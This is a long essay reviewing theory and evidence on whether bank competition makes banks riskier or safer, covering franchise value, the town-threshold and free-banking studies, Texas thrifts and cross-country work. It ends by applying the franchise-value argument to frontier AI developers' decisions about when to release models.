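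Boyd and colleagues admit that the rest of the prediction looks odd. When competition is strong enough, banks have thinner margins and a larger share of their money in risky loans, yet they fail less often. People would expect the opposite if they assumed that the riskiness of each loan was fixed, but in this model every loan gets safer as the loan rate falls.

De Nicolò and Lucchetta go further and argue that the older theory can fail even when the bank chooses its own risk. In their model, care is costly, and the bank settles on a chance of success of

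p = [(X − R) × I + X × k] / α

Here X is what the bank's investments pay per unit if they succeed, R is what it has promised depositors per unit, I is the amount deposited, k is the bank's capital and α measures how costly care is. The expression in square brackets is what the owners receive if the investments succeed. If deposits are fixed, a higher R reduces this amount and the bank takes more risk, as Keeley and Hellmann and colleagues would expect. But higher deposit rates also lead more people to become depositors and fewer to run banks, so each bank has more deposits. Suppose X is 1.20, k is 1 and a bank holds deposits of 10 at an R of 1.05. Its owners would receive 2.70. If R rises to 1.08, that falls to 2.40. Deposits of 12.5 would bring it back to 2.70, and any more would make the bank more careful than before. In De Nicolò and Lucchetta's model, the inflow is always large enough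 to make the bank more careful.

This argument depends heavily on that inflow. If competition mostly moves savings between banks, as Hellmann and colleagues believe, little new money will offset the higher cost of deposits. The technology of lending also matters. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2011) find that perfect competition produces the lowest feasible bank risk if banks are relatively efficient at screening and monitoring borrowers, or if screening and monitoring get cheaper with scale.

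### When only some loans go bad

In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, either every borrower repays or none does. If none does, the bank fails whatever its profit margin, because no realistic amount of interest could cover the loss of the whole loan book. In an ordinary bad year, only some borrowers default, and interest from the good loans covers losses on the bad ones. When competition lowers the loan rate, that interest covers less of those losses. This margin effect works against the risk-shifting effect.

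The size of the cushion is easy to calculate. Let r be the interest rate on loans, c the rate on deposits and λ the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults. Ignoring capital, the bank fails if the share of its loans that default exceeds

(r − c) / (r + λ)

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, put both effects into one model by letting defaults be partly correlated. Whether a borrower defaults depends on both its own luck and the state of the economy. If the correlation is 0, only luck matters, and a bank with many borrowers can predict almost exactly how many will default. If it is 1, only the economy matters, and all borrowers succeed or fail together, as in Boyd and de Nicoló.

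In the main numerical case of *Competition and the risk of bank failure* (Dos Santos Ferreira and Modesto, 2021), deposits cost the bank nothing and it loses 45 percent of any loan that defaults. The table below uses those two figures and the same bell-shaped distribution of luck and economic conditions. The second column, which links the loan rate to the chance that a borrower defaults, is made up for illustration.

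| Loan rate | Borrower's chance of default | Share of defaults that ruins the bank | Bank's chance of failure, correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0% | 18.2% | 6.9% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 8% | 5.0% | 15.1% | 5.3% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| 6% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 2.0% |

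For readers who want to check the figures, the formula is

chance of failure = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)] / √ρ )

where p is the borrower's chance of default, x is the ruinous share of defaults, ρ is the correlation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Competition increases from the top of the table to the bottom. With a correlation of 1, the bank fails as often as a single borrower, so more competition always makes it safer. With a correlation of 0.2, competition makes the bank safer at first, because borrowers become safer faster than the cushion shrinks as the loan rate falls from 10 to 6 percent. Below 6 percent the margin effect is stronger, and at 2 percent the bank is much more likely to fail than at 10 percent. A graph of failure risk against the number of banks would be U-shaped, with the lowest risk at a moderate level of competition.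 With a correlation of 0.8, the turning point comes later, at a loan rate of around 4 percent. With no correlation, the bank would not fail at any of these rates, because the share of defaults would always equal the average in the second column, which is below the ruinous share.

In the bottom row, the bank is in more danger when its loans are less correlated, because its margin is so thin that one default in every 23 loans ruins it. When borrowers all default or all repay together, that happens in only 2 years out of 100, but when their defaults are loosely correlated, it is fairly common for 5 or 6 percent of them to default in a year, which is enough to ruin the bank.

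According to Dos Santos Ferreira and Modesto, Martinez-Miera and Repullo prove that the margin effect dominates once there are enough banks. The other arm of the U, where competition makes banks safer, comes from numerical simulation, and it extends to a larger number of banks when defaults are more correlated. The case against very intense competition is therefore better supported than the case for breaking up a monopoly.

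Martinez-Miera and Repullo also find that the U-shape survives when failure costs a bank its franchise value. The table shows why. In their model, a bank affects its risk only through lending, so franchise value can change the loan rate a given number of banks charge but not the chance of failure at each rate. As long as more rivals still lead to lower loan rates, competition moves banks along the same curve relating loan rates to the chance of failure.

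### Borrowers who differ from one another

Martinez-Miera and Repullo kept Boyd and de Nicoló's assumption that all borrowers choose from the same set of projects and so make the same choice. Dos Santos Ferreira and Modesto argue that this assumption produces the stability result. In their model, each firm has a single project that it cannot change. All the projects have the same average return, but some are safer than others. When the loan rate goes up, the safest firms stop borrowing. For instance, a firm certain to earn 10 percent will not borrow at 12, but a firm with a one-in-four chance of earning 40 percent might. Higher loan rates therefore still leave the bank with riskier borrowers, even though no firm has switched to a riskier project.

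Since firms differ, a recession does not bankrupt all of them, even if the state of the economy is the only source of risk. The weakest fail in a mild recession, and most fail in a severe one. The bank's margin then determines how severe a recession it can survive, whereas the margin makes no difference in the model with identical borrowers and perfect correlation.

Dos Santos Ferreira and Modesto still find a loan rate above which the risk-shifting effect is stronger, but they show that two or more competing banks would never charge that much. In one of their examples, where deposits cost 2 percent and a defaulted loan loses 20 percent of its value, their equations imply that the bank is safest when it lends at about 8.6 percent. A monopolist would charge 12.4 percent, whereas two competing banks would charge 5.3 percent. Adding one rival therefore lowers the loan rate below the safest level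 and leaves the banks more fragile than the monopolist was, and further rivals make them more fragile still.

However, the proof relies on a strong assumption about risk. In the model, projects range evenly from certain failure to certain success, and the safest ones drop out first, so the average borrower defaults at least half the time, and no ordinary bank lends on those terms. The paper is more persuasive on the general point that treating borrowers as identical suppresses the margin effect when risks are highly correlated. That point does not depend on how project risks are distributed.

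### Banks that choose their borrowers

A bank whose borrowers have become safer can lend to other people instead. *Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping, 2014) cites a reply by Wagner (2010), who showed that Boyd and de Nicoló's result may reverse once banks have some control over the riskiness of their loans.

Suppose a bank can lend to safer or riskier firms, and riskier firms pay more interest. The margins below are what the bank earns on a loan of 100 if the firm repays. If the firm defaults, the bank fails and its owners get nothing. Now suppose competition forces the bank to charge every firm 1 less on such a loan.

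| Chance of default | Margin before | Expected profit before | Margin after | Expected profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9.4 | 9.024 | 8.4 | 8.064 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 9.025 | 8.5 | 8.075 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 9.000 | 9.0 | 8.100 |

Before the change, the bank does best by lending to firms that default 5 percent of the time. Cheaper loans make those firms more careful, and their chance of default falls to, say, 4 percent. If the bank kept lending to them, it would be safer, as Boyd and de Nicoló predict. But it now does best by lending to firms that default 10 percent of the time, because a riskier firm still pays the same amount extra, while the bank loses less profit in a default. Switching to riskier firms therefore raises the bank's risk by more than its old customers' caution lowers it.

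This is the franchise-value argument again, except that competition for loans, rather than deposits, erodes the profits a bank stands to lose. A bank could also take more risk without switching customers, by relaxing the conditions on its loans, spending less on monitoring borrowers, or operating with less capital. Wagner's reply seems to me hard to avoid for any bank with these options, though it assumes that the bank can tell risky firms from safe ones before lending to them.

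### Banks that take more care and still fail more often

Arping's own model raises a different problem for the competition-fragility view. Arping shows that banks can be more cautious when margins are thin and more careless when they are wide, even though competition still makes banks more likely to fail.

In the models of Hellmann and colleagues, a gamble either pays off or fails outright. In Arping's model, the return on the bank's loans can fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, which is higher if the bank monitors its loans carefully. Suppose the maximum is 160 with ordinary care and 180 with extra care, and every return between zero and the maximum is equally likely. After using its safe assets, the bank still needs at least 20 from these loans to pay its depositors.

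| Needed to pay depositors | Chance of failure, ordinary care | Chance of failure, extra care | Reduction from extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 11.1% | 1.4 points |
| 30 | 18.8% | 16.7% | 2.1 points |

If competition for deposits raises the amount needed from 20 to 30, extra care prevents more failures than it used to, so a bank with a franchise to protect has more reason to take it. But competition also weakens that reason, because it lowers franchise value and because a bank that owes more passes more of its losses on to the insurer. In this example, protecting the franchise would give the bank less reason to take extra care than before only if franchise value fell by more than a third.

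Arping finds that competition can make banks more or less careful, but that it makes them more careful if they owe little relative to their assets. Weakly capitalized banks may respond by taking more risk. The chance of failure rises in both cases. When banks take extra care, they do so in response to greater danger, and the care never fully removes it. In the table, when a bank responds to competition by switching from ordinary to extra care, its chance of failure still rises from 12.5 to 16.7 percent.

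Competition can also reduce the capital banks hold voluntarily. In Arping's model, very profitable banks hold as much capital as they can to protect their franchise, while banks in competitive markets tend to hold the legal minimum.

A regulator who saw lending standards improve could therefore wrongly conclude that banks had become safer. A low failure rate is also poor evidence that franchise value has made banks careful, because it may reflect comfortable profits rather than prudent management.

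### What decides between the theories

The strength of Boyd and de Nicoló's argument largely depends on whether the borrower or the bank chooses the risk. It is strongest when a bank has no good way to control what borrowers do with its money and cannot easily replace them. It is weaker when a bank writes detailed conditions into its loans or can quickly move into a riskier line of business. The savings and loan associations that deregulation allowed into new kinds of lending in the 1980s look more like the second kind of institution, so their case favors the competition-fragility view.

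Even when borrowers choose how much risk to take, higher loan rates may not make them take more. In *Bank Competition and Risk-Taking under Market Integration*, Dam and Sengupta (2020) model firms whose returns diminish as they invest more. A higher loan rate can then make firms take either more or less risk, depending on how responsive output is to investment at different scales. If it makes them take less, Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism reverses, and competition that lowers loan rates makes borrowers riskier.

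A profit margin protects a bank more when its loan losses are less correlated. If a bank lends to a single industry in a single town, most of its loans may fail together, and a slightly higher interest rate would not save it. Lower rates that keep borrowers from defaulting would help it more. A bank with thousands of borrowers in different trades has smaller losses at any one time, and the margin often determines whether it survives.

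The same reform can have opposite effects depending on how concentrated the market already is. Adding a second or third bank to a monopolized market might make lending safer, but adding a thirtieth to a crowded one probably would not. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2026), in *Interest Rates, Market Power, and Financial Stability*, find a similar reversal in the effect of interest rates. When safe rates fall, banks in competitive markets earn thinner margins and take more risk, but banks in monopolistic markets take less risk.

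But a market's place on the curve depends on more than its number of banks. Dam and Sengupta point out that competition has increased mostly because separate local markets have merged, as when American states lifted their limits on branching. Such a merger brings each bank new customers as well as new rivals. If it adds borrowers faster than depositors, demand for loans can exceed the money available to lend, and loan rates may rise even though more banks are competing. The effect on risk can then be the opposite of adding the same number of banks to a single market. Dam and Sengupta conclude that the disagreement among economists is inherent in the problem.

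## What the evidence on banks shows

Comparing the numbers of banks and bank failures across towns would not show whether competition makes banks riskier. A booming town attracts new banks and encourages existing ones to lend freely, so competition and risk can rise together without either causing the other. Failures also leave fewer banks behind, which can make a risky market look concentrated. A good test needs an event that changed competition for reasons unrelated to local business conditions, and such events are rare.

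### Towns above and below 6,000 people

The cleanest test uses a nineteenth-century American banking rule. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied national banks, which operated under a federal charter. Starting a national bank required at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a larger one, based on the latest ten-yearly census. A census that put a town above 6,000 therefore doubled the capital needed to start a rival national bank there, without changing the rules for existing banks.

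The period has other advantages. Each bank could have only one office, so competition was local. As Carlson and colleagues point out, there was also no central bank, deposit insurance or prospect of a bailout, so bankers could not count on the government to cover their losses.

The data cover every national bank from 1867 to 1904. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a summary of the research on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports more than 110,000 balance sheets from over 7,000 banks. Carlson and colleagues started with towns of fewer than 6,000 people and compared those that crossed that threshold in the 1870, 1880 or 1890 census with those that stayed below it. Their method, regression discontinuity, relies on towns close to the cutoff. A town of 5,900 people and a town of 6,100 should be alike in most respects, so a sudden difference at 6,000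 probably comes from the rule.

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) later re-ran the published analysis in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*. The table gives the main estimates from their reproduction. Every row except the first describes banks that were already operating when the census came out.

| Over the next ten years | Average, all towns | Difference where entry became harder |
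|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer |
| Growth in a bank's loans | 27 percent | 12 to 15 points lower |
| Capital as a share of assets | 29 percent | about 3 points higher |
| Banks with large holdings of seized collateral | 7 percent | 8 points lower |
| Banks that failed | 4 percent | 7 to 9 points lower |

These results favor the competition-fragility view. Banks that were better protected from new rivals lent less, held more capital and failed less often. The threat of a new competitor seems to have made banking more dangerous, even though most of the towns had only one or two national banks. In models with a U-shaped relationship, an extra competitor is most likely to make banking safer in markets with so few banks.

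The drop in failures is larger than the average failure rate because the average covers all the towns, while the drop is measured at the cutoff. If the estimate is right, at least 7 percent of banks in towns just under 6,000 people failed within ten years. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because one version of the estimate uses about 1,100 observations, each following one bank for a decade, and only around 45 of those would have ended in failure at the average rate. In a 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues put the drop at about 5 percentage points.

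Calef and colleagues found a few coding errors that made little difference, but the lending result was sensitive to extreme values. The original analysis replaces the top and bottom 1 percent of loan growth figures with less extreme ones. When Calef and colleagues dropped those banks instead, the gap shrank to between 7 and 11 points and in most versions was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the rule kept new banks out also weakened when they controlled for growth in local manufacturing and farming, although in one version this cut the observations below the cutoff from 441 to 142. They fully reproduced the result on bank failures but did not try alternative versions of it. Extreme values are less of a concern for that result because failure is a yes-or-no outcome.

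It is less clear why competition had this effect. Carlson and colleagues did not measure franchise value, but they found that the difference in loan growth was about as large in towns where no new bank arrived, and that loan growth slowed in the protected towns as soon as the census came out. This suggests that bankers who feared a new rival had been lending heavily to leave no room for one.

Franchise value could restrain a banker in a protected town, who has more to lose from bad loans. But a banker who lends too freely to keep a rival out is also trying to preserve future profits. This banker takes risks to protect the franchise, and might take more if it were more valuable. Carlson and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data do not distinguish between them.

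The barriers to entry that made banks safer also hurt local economies. Ten years after a census, the towns with higher barriers had lower farm output per person and, after 1880, less capital invested in manufacturing.

### When states let in new banks

Before 1837, opening a bank in the United States generally required a charter from the state government, and states kept charters scarce to protect existing banks. Michigan passed a free banking law in 1837, New York and Georgia followed in 1838, and other states did so later. Under these laws, anyone could open a bank by meeting fixed requirements, typically a minimum amount of capital and enough government bonds or mortgages to back its banknotes. *Bank Deregulation, Competition and Economic Growth* (Ager and Spargoli, 2013) compared counties in states that had adopted the laws with counties in states that had not. Regulation at the time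 did not aim to prevent bank failures, so an implicit guarantee is unlikely to explain the paper's findings.

After a state passed a free banking law, the share of its banks that were new rose by 35 percent of the average, and the share that failed by 137 percent. Output per person rose by 20 percent of its average, and loans per person by 62 percent. Ager and Spargoli conclude that the additional failures did not harm long-run growth, but they make no claim about the short run.

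They count this as support for the competition-fragility view, but another of their results fits the franchise-value explanation badly. Easier entry should have reduced the future profits of existing banks and made them more reckless. Yet those banks were no more likely to fail than before, and less likely to close for other reasons. The additional failures seem to have come mainly from the new banks. Free banking also ended the states' power to choose who could run a bank, so the newcomers may have been weaker or less experienced. The study is therefore better evidence that easy entry leads to failures than that it does so by reducing franchise value.

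States also chose when to pass the laws, unlike the towns that happened to grow past 6,000 people. New York acted partly because people thought the old system corrupt and wanted more credit. Ager and Spargoli address this by comparing neighboring counties across state borders, among other checks, and their results remain.

Evidence from later reforms supports the opposite view. From the 1970s to the 1990s, American states lifted their limits on bank branching. Jayaratne and Strahan found that banks' operating costs and loan losses then fell, according to Furlong and Kwan's *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005), apparently because efficient banks grew at the expense of inefficient ones. Some of the benefit went to borrowers as lower interest rates. This is some of the best evidence for the competition-stability view, although better management explains these results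 at least as well as safer borrowers do.

The branching reforms are harder to interpret than the 6,000-person rule because they changed several things at once. A bank that can open branches elsewhere faces new rivals, but it can also spread its loans over a wider area and may merge with another bank. Carlson and colleagues also cite Jiang and others, who used the timing of the reforms and the distance between states to isolate the threat of new competition. They found that this threat made banks take more risk.

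### Savings and loans in the Texas crash

None of this research measures franchise value directly. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, tested both steps of the argument on Texas thrifts: that more competition lowers franchise value, and that lower franchise value leads to more risk.

Only five thrifts in Texas had publicly traded shares, so Gan could not use share prices to measure franchise value. Gan instead used each thrift's 1984 profit as a percentage of its assets, assuming that a thrift that was profitable then was likely to be profitable later. Unlike a share price, this measure does not include the value of the deposit guarantee.

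On the first step, thrifts in cities with more competitors were less profitable. Gan's estimate implies that a second thrift in a city lowered the first one's annual profit by about 0.7 percent of its assets, which is large compared with the 0.22 percent that the average urban thrift earned. But all the factors in the estimate, including the number of thrifts, explained only 6 percent of the variation in profits among urban thrifts. In rural areas the number of rivals had no detectable effect on profits, perhaps because 85 percent of rural thrifts were the only one in their town.

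For the second step, Gan used the collapse of the Texas property market. Oil prices crashed in 1986, and a new federal tax law made property less attractive to investors. Office buildings in the Southwest lost 30 percent of their value between 1985 and 1987, and current profits at Texas thrifts disappeared. A thrift with no current profits has only its future business to protect. As in the models of Marcus and Suarez, it should take either as little risk as possible or as much as possible.

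Gan looked at two signs of gambling. One was direct investment in property development. A thrift might put only $1,000 into a partnership with a developer and then lend the partnership far more, so even a small percentage of assets in direct investment could indicate a large bet. The other was brokered deposits, which brokers gathered from savers across the country and placed in large bundles. Thrifts attracted these deposits by offering high interest rates, and they needed high-yielding investments to pay the interest.

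| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Other states, 1984 | Other states, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

The differences among Texas thrifts also widened, as the theory predicts, and those that took on more risk tended to have lower franchise value. Among urban thrifts that survived to 1987, those whose predicted profit was higher by 1 percent of assets were about 32 percentage points less likely to have increased property investment. The pattern for brokered deposits was similar but weaker. Rural thrifts, which the crash appears to have largely spared, showed no such pattern.

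Most studies of franchise value have the problem that an unmeasured trait, such as good management, could make a thrift both profitable and careful. The crash helps because, if this distorts the measured relationship by about the same amount every year, the distortion cancels out when Gan compares the crash years with other years. The relationship between low franchise value and high risk became stronger in 1986 and 1987, though for brokered deposits the change was statistically significant only after Gan accounted for how much each thrift had borrowed.

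Outside the crash years, however, Gan found no significant relationship between franchise value and risk. This might mean that franchise value matters mostly when a firm is in trouble and has to decide whether to gamble, or that it is too hard to measure in normal times.

Franchise value also did not predict which thrifts failed. The 26 that failed by 1987 had about the same predicted franchise value as the others. Gan attributes this to regulators letting many insolvent thrifts stay open. Supervision was certainly weak. When the regulator's district office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, a quarter of the staff did not go with it, and most thrifts went unexamined from 1983 to 1985. Even with this explanation, the study provides evidence only about the risks thrifts chose, not about whether franchise value kept them in business.

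The largest thrifts also differed from the rest. Among the 14 with assets above $1 billion, higher franchise value was associated with more risk in one of the main estimates. Five of the 14 failed, and the result disappears when Gan analyzes only the survivors. A sample this small is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that franchise value restrains very large firms.

### A restraint that faded

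Tests of the second step before Gan's study gave mixed results. Gan notes that the results of some tests depended on the years covered, and that Gorton and Rosen (1995) found well-capitalized banks making choices that franchise value did not explain. Furlong and Kwan offer an explanation for both findings in a preliminary draft from 2005.

One study of 626 American bank holding companies from 1986 to 2003 measured franchise value by dividing the market value of each company's shares by the book value of its equity. Because risk can itself affect a share price, the study first predicted this ratio from each company's mix of business and operating efficiency, then tested whether companies with higher predicted values took less risk.

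Over the whole period, banks with higher franchise value held more capital, had fewer overdue loans, and had share prices that moved less for company-specific reasons. All but the largest also had a lower estimated risk of bankruptcy. But when Furlong and Kwan analyzed each quarter separately, they found that most of these relationships were strong until about 1995 and then weakened or disappeared. For the largest banks, the relationship with bankruptcy risk even reversed slightly after 1999.

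Franchise value was rising over the same period. Furlong and Kwan estimate that the franchise value the market expected to last roughly tripled at large banking companies between the late 1980s and the 1990s, and doubled at the rest. Banks had more to lose, but differences in franchise value between them no longer predicted much about how carefully they behaved.

Furlong and Kwan's explanation is that banks also built up much more capital in the 1990s. In the model they use, a bank far from insolvency has little to gain from gambling at the insurer's expense and little chance of losing its franchise through a moderate increase in risk, so changing its franchise value has almost no effect on what it does. Closer supervision may have had the same result, and so may uninsured lenders who charged risky banks more. These changes happened together, so the data cannot show which mattered. Furlong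 and Kwan also excluded companies that were insolvent or whose shares were nearly worthless. Franchise value should matter most for those companies, so the paper may understate its effect in a crisis. The data end in 2003, before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

Franchise value could also encourage risk in a way that the no-gambling condition leaves out. Lenders may be more willing to lend to a bank with a profitable core business, because they expect its future profits to repay them, and the bank could use the money to make a larger bet. Suppose lenders will finance a gamble of 10 for a bank with poor prospects and 50 for one with good prospects. The second bank has more to lose if it is closed, but a successful gamble would also bring it five times as much.

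The American data give some reason to doubt that this was typical. In Furlong and Kwan's sample, companies with higher franchise value financed less of their business with borrowed money, at least until the mid-1990s. In the nineteenth-century towns, protected banks relied less on deposits, by about 5 percent of assets. But these are averages across whole balance sheets, so they would not reveal a few well-regarded banks that used easy credit to make large bets.

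### Why the answer differs between countries

The American studies do not show how far their results depend on American institutions. In *Bank competition and stability*, Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2011) asked why competition seems more dangerous in some countries than in others.

They measured market power with the Lerner index, the gap between a bank's price and its marginal cost as a share of the price. A bank that charges 10 for something that costs it 8 to provide has a Lerner index of 0.2. They measured stability with the Z-score, which is usually calculated as

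Z = (profit + capital) / typical fluctuation in profit

with everything expressed as a percentage of assets and the fluctuation measured by the standard deviation. If a bank earns 1 percent, has capital of 9 percent and sees its profit fluctuate by 1 percent, its Z-score is 10. Its profit would have to fall by ten standard deviations to wipe out its capital.

On average, banks with more market power were more stable. A one-standard-deviation fall in market power was associated with a 20 percent lower Z-score, which would take the bank in the example from 10 to 8. Beck and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a country with more generous deposit insurance and stricter limits on what banks may do, changes that many people expected after the crisis of 2007 to 2009. There, the same fall in market power would be associated with a 38 percent lower Z-score, which would take the bank from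 10 to 6.2.

To explain the variation, Beck and colleagues treat any measured effect of market power as a mixture:

measured effect = p × F + (1 − p) × S

F is the effect of market power on bank stability if the competition-fragility view is right, and it is positive. S is the effect if the competition-stability view is right, and it is negative. The weight p, between 0 and 1, reflects how closely conditions in the country match the competition-fragility view. A country's laws and institutions can change F, S or p.

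Generous deposit insurance should strengthen the effect of competition on bank risk, because it creates moral hazard. But the nineteenth-century towns had no deposit insurance, and competition still seems to have made their banks riskier. Deposit insurance therefore seems to strengthen the effect without being necessary for it.

Good credit records should bring S closer to zero. Borrowers who know that every bank will hear about a default have a reason to choose safe projects even when interest rates are high, which weakens the risk-shifting effect and makes market power less harmful. Consistent with this, Beck and colleagues found that competition was associated with a larger loss of stability in countries where lenders shared more credit information. A policy that makes borrowers safer can therefore make competition between banks look more dangerous.

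The link between competition and instability was stronger in countries with strict limits on banks' activities, even though such limits might seem to protect against gambling. Beck and colleagues associate these limits with herding, in which banks crowd into the same kinds of business. A government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together than one that fails alone, so each bank has a reason to take the same risks as the others. The link between competition and instability was also stronger in countries where banks resembled one another.

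Beck and colleagues compare banks within the same country and year, so a national recession or a change in the law cannot by itself explain the result. They do not claim that market power causes stability. Part of the relationship is probably built into the measures, because profit is used to calculate both market power and stability. If the bank in the example raised its prices and earned 2 percent instead of 1, its Z-score would rise from 10 to 11 even if it made the same loans. As in Arping's model, the bank would be safer without having become more careful.

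### What counts as competition

Researchers have studied at least three different things under the name "bank competition": concentration, pricing power and ease of entry. These do not always change together.

Concentration, the share of the market held by the largest banks, is easy to calculate but depends on how the market is defined. Furlong and Kwan report that the ten largest American bank holding companies had 35 percent of the industry's assets in 1992 and 61 percent in 2004. Many of the mergers behind this increase joined banks from different states, so concentration rose much less within local markets.

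The Lerner index measures pricing power, which is a closer proxy for franchise value because that value comes from prices above cost. But a bank can also have a wide margin because its costs are unusually low. Furlong and Kwan found that operating efficiency was the most consistent source of franchise value in their sample. An efficient bank therefore has franchise value to lose even in a competitive market, and a monopoly may have very little if it is badly run.

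Ease of entry affects how banks behave before any rival appears. In towns where no new bank opened after a census, lending differed according to how much capital a new bank would have needed. Measuring concentration by the number of banks would miss this effect, because that number had not changed in these towns.

These differences can produce results that look contradictory. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found systemic banking crises to be rarer both in countries with more concentrated banking and in countries with more competitive banking. Both findings could be true if a few large banks compete hard with one another. But later replications found that the effect of competition was small and not statistically significant, including one that used the same method and countries with revised data. Results for concentration depended on the method and on how the researchers defined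 stability.

Stability is at least as hard to measure. Some studies use the share of loans that have gone bad, but Gan points out that, as in Keeley's test, bad loans may themselves make franchise value look low. Others use the failure of individual banks, which is different from the collapse of a banking system. Suppose a country has one bank with a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and reform replaces it with ten smaller banks that each have a 4 percent chance. If they fail independently, the annual chance of at least one failure rises from 2 percent to about 34 percent, but the chance that the country loses all its banks falls almost to zero. Whether the reform made banking safer depends on which of these risks matters more.

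### What an average near zero can hide

Studies use so many methods and measures that almost any position has a published result to support it. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?*, Havránek and Žigraiová (2015) tried to summarize all the results, collecting 598 estimates from 31 studies and recording 35 features of how each study was done. A huge number of combinations of these features could explain why results differ, so they used Bayesian model averaging, which considers many combinations and gives more weight to those that fit the data better.

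On average, studies of banks have found little relationship between competition and stability in either direction. The studies show moderate publication bias, meaning that some results were more likely than others to be published, but correcting for it did not change the conclusion. The studies' results also varied systematically with how researchers measured competition and stability.

A later replication also found that the average effect was too small to matter economically. It got the same result from a separate set of 35 studies that the original had left out, so the choice of studies is unlikely to explain the finding. The replication was less able to confirm which features of a study raise or lower its results. Those findings changed with how the replicators coded the studies and which statistical procedure they used, as did estimates of what an ideally designed study would find.

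An average near zero could mean that competition has no effect on banks, or that large effects cancel out. In Beck and colleagues' formula, suppose F is 20 and S is −20. The measured effect is zero if the two theories have equal weight, 12 in a country where p is 0.8, and −12 in one where p is 0.2. A researcher who pooled the two countries would find no average effect, even though competition affects banks in both and their regulators would be wrong to ignore it.

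A curved relationship can have the same effect in the many studies that estimate a straight line. Suppose five markets, from least to most competitive, have bank failure rates of 6, 4, 3, 4 and 6 percent. The failure rate halves and then doubles as competition increases, but the straight line that best fits the five points is flat.

Poor measurement also pushes estimates toward zero. In a simple comparison, if half of the variation in a measure of competition is random error, the estimated effect will be about half the true one. This is a serious concern when studies use the number of banks as a proxy for competition and last year's profit as a proxy for franchise value. It is also a reason to give more weight to the study of nineteenth-century towns than to a typical estimate in the pool, since the law set the cost of entry and the researchers know exactly what it was. That study appeared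 too late for Havránek and Žigraiová to include.

A large effect can look weak when it is badly measured, but that doesn't show that the true effect is large. Supporters of either theory could use the same excuse to dismiss any result they disliked. If more competition usually made banks much riskier, or usually made them much safer, the average of the 598 estimates would probably be further from zero.

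## The case that AI developers with more to lose will take fewer risks

Much of the disagreement about banks concerns their borrowers, who may take more risk when loans are expensive. An AI developer has no obvious equivalent to these borrowers. It decides how long to test a model, and charging customers less would not make the model safer. Someone who expects franchise value to restrain developers can therefore set aside the main argument for the competition-stability view and start from the simpler case that Hellmann and colleagues studied, in which the firm chooses its own risk. If the average result for banks is near zero because two opposite effects cancel out, an industry with only one of those effects could behave more predictably.

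### Matching the parts

| In the bank model | For a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Deposits | Money from investors |
| Loans | Model releases |
| A gamble | Releasing a model early or with too little testing |
| Closure by the regulator | Losing its customers, its permission to operate or its solvency |
| Bidding up deposit rates | Cutting prices and racing to release first |
| Legal limits on branching and entry | Training costs, a head start, and scarce chips, data and talent |

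The last row draws on *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, in which Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. If they are right, technology could give leading developers the kind of market power that banks once got from the law.

Investors in an AI developer are only loosely comparable to bank depositors, but the difference helps the argument. Unlike insured depositors, investors could lose everything they put in, so they have a reason to ask how the developer uses their money. Commercial insurance is unlikely to remove that risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed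 the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

A developer could close because its customers left, a court awarded damages it could not pay, or a government withdrew its permission. In June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) wrote that investors now had to ask whether the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion allowed for a government willing to shut off its main product overnight. This is probably the closest any frontier developer has come to the equivalent of losing a bank charter. But the order covered two models, not the whole company, and they were available again on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

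A price cut lowers an AI developer's profit from each customer, as a higher deposit rate does for a bank, and so reduces its franchise value. A release race instead raises the immediate reward for skipping tests, because the first company to offer a new capability may win customers who would otherwise go to a rival.

### The release condition

The no-gambling condition has a close equivalent for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Let G be the extra profit from releasing now instead of after more testing. Let p be the chance that the early release causes a disaster that ends the business, and let V be the franchise value. The developer waits if

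G ≤ p × V

This assumes that more testing would remove the danger entirely. If testing would only reduce the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 2 percent, p is 1 percentage point.

As an illustration, suppose that releasing now would gain a developer $2 billion and that p is 1 percent.

| Franchise value | Expected loss from releasing now | Gain from releasing now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
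| $500 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | Indifferent |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | Release |

Under the same condition, a developer with $500 billion to lose waits if the chance of disaster is above 0.4 percent, while one with $100 billion to lose waits only if it is above 2 percent. The difference in franchise value changes the decision only when the chance is between those two figures. At 0.1 percent both developers would release, and at 5 percent both would wait.

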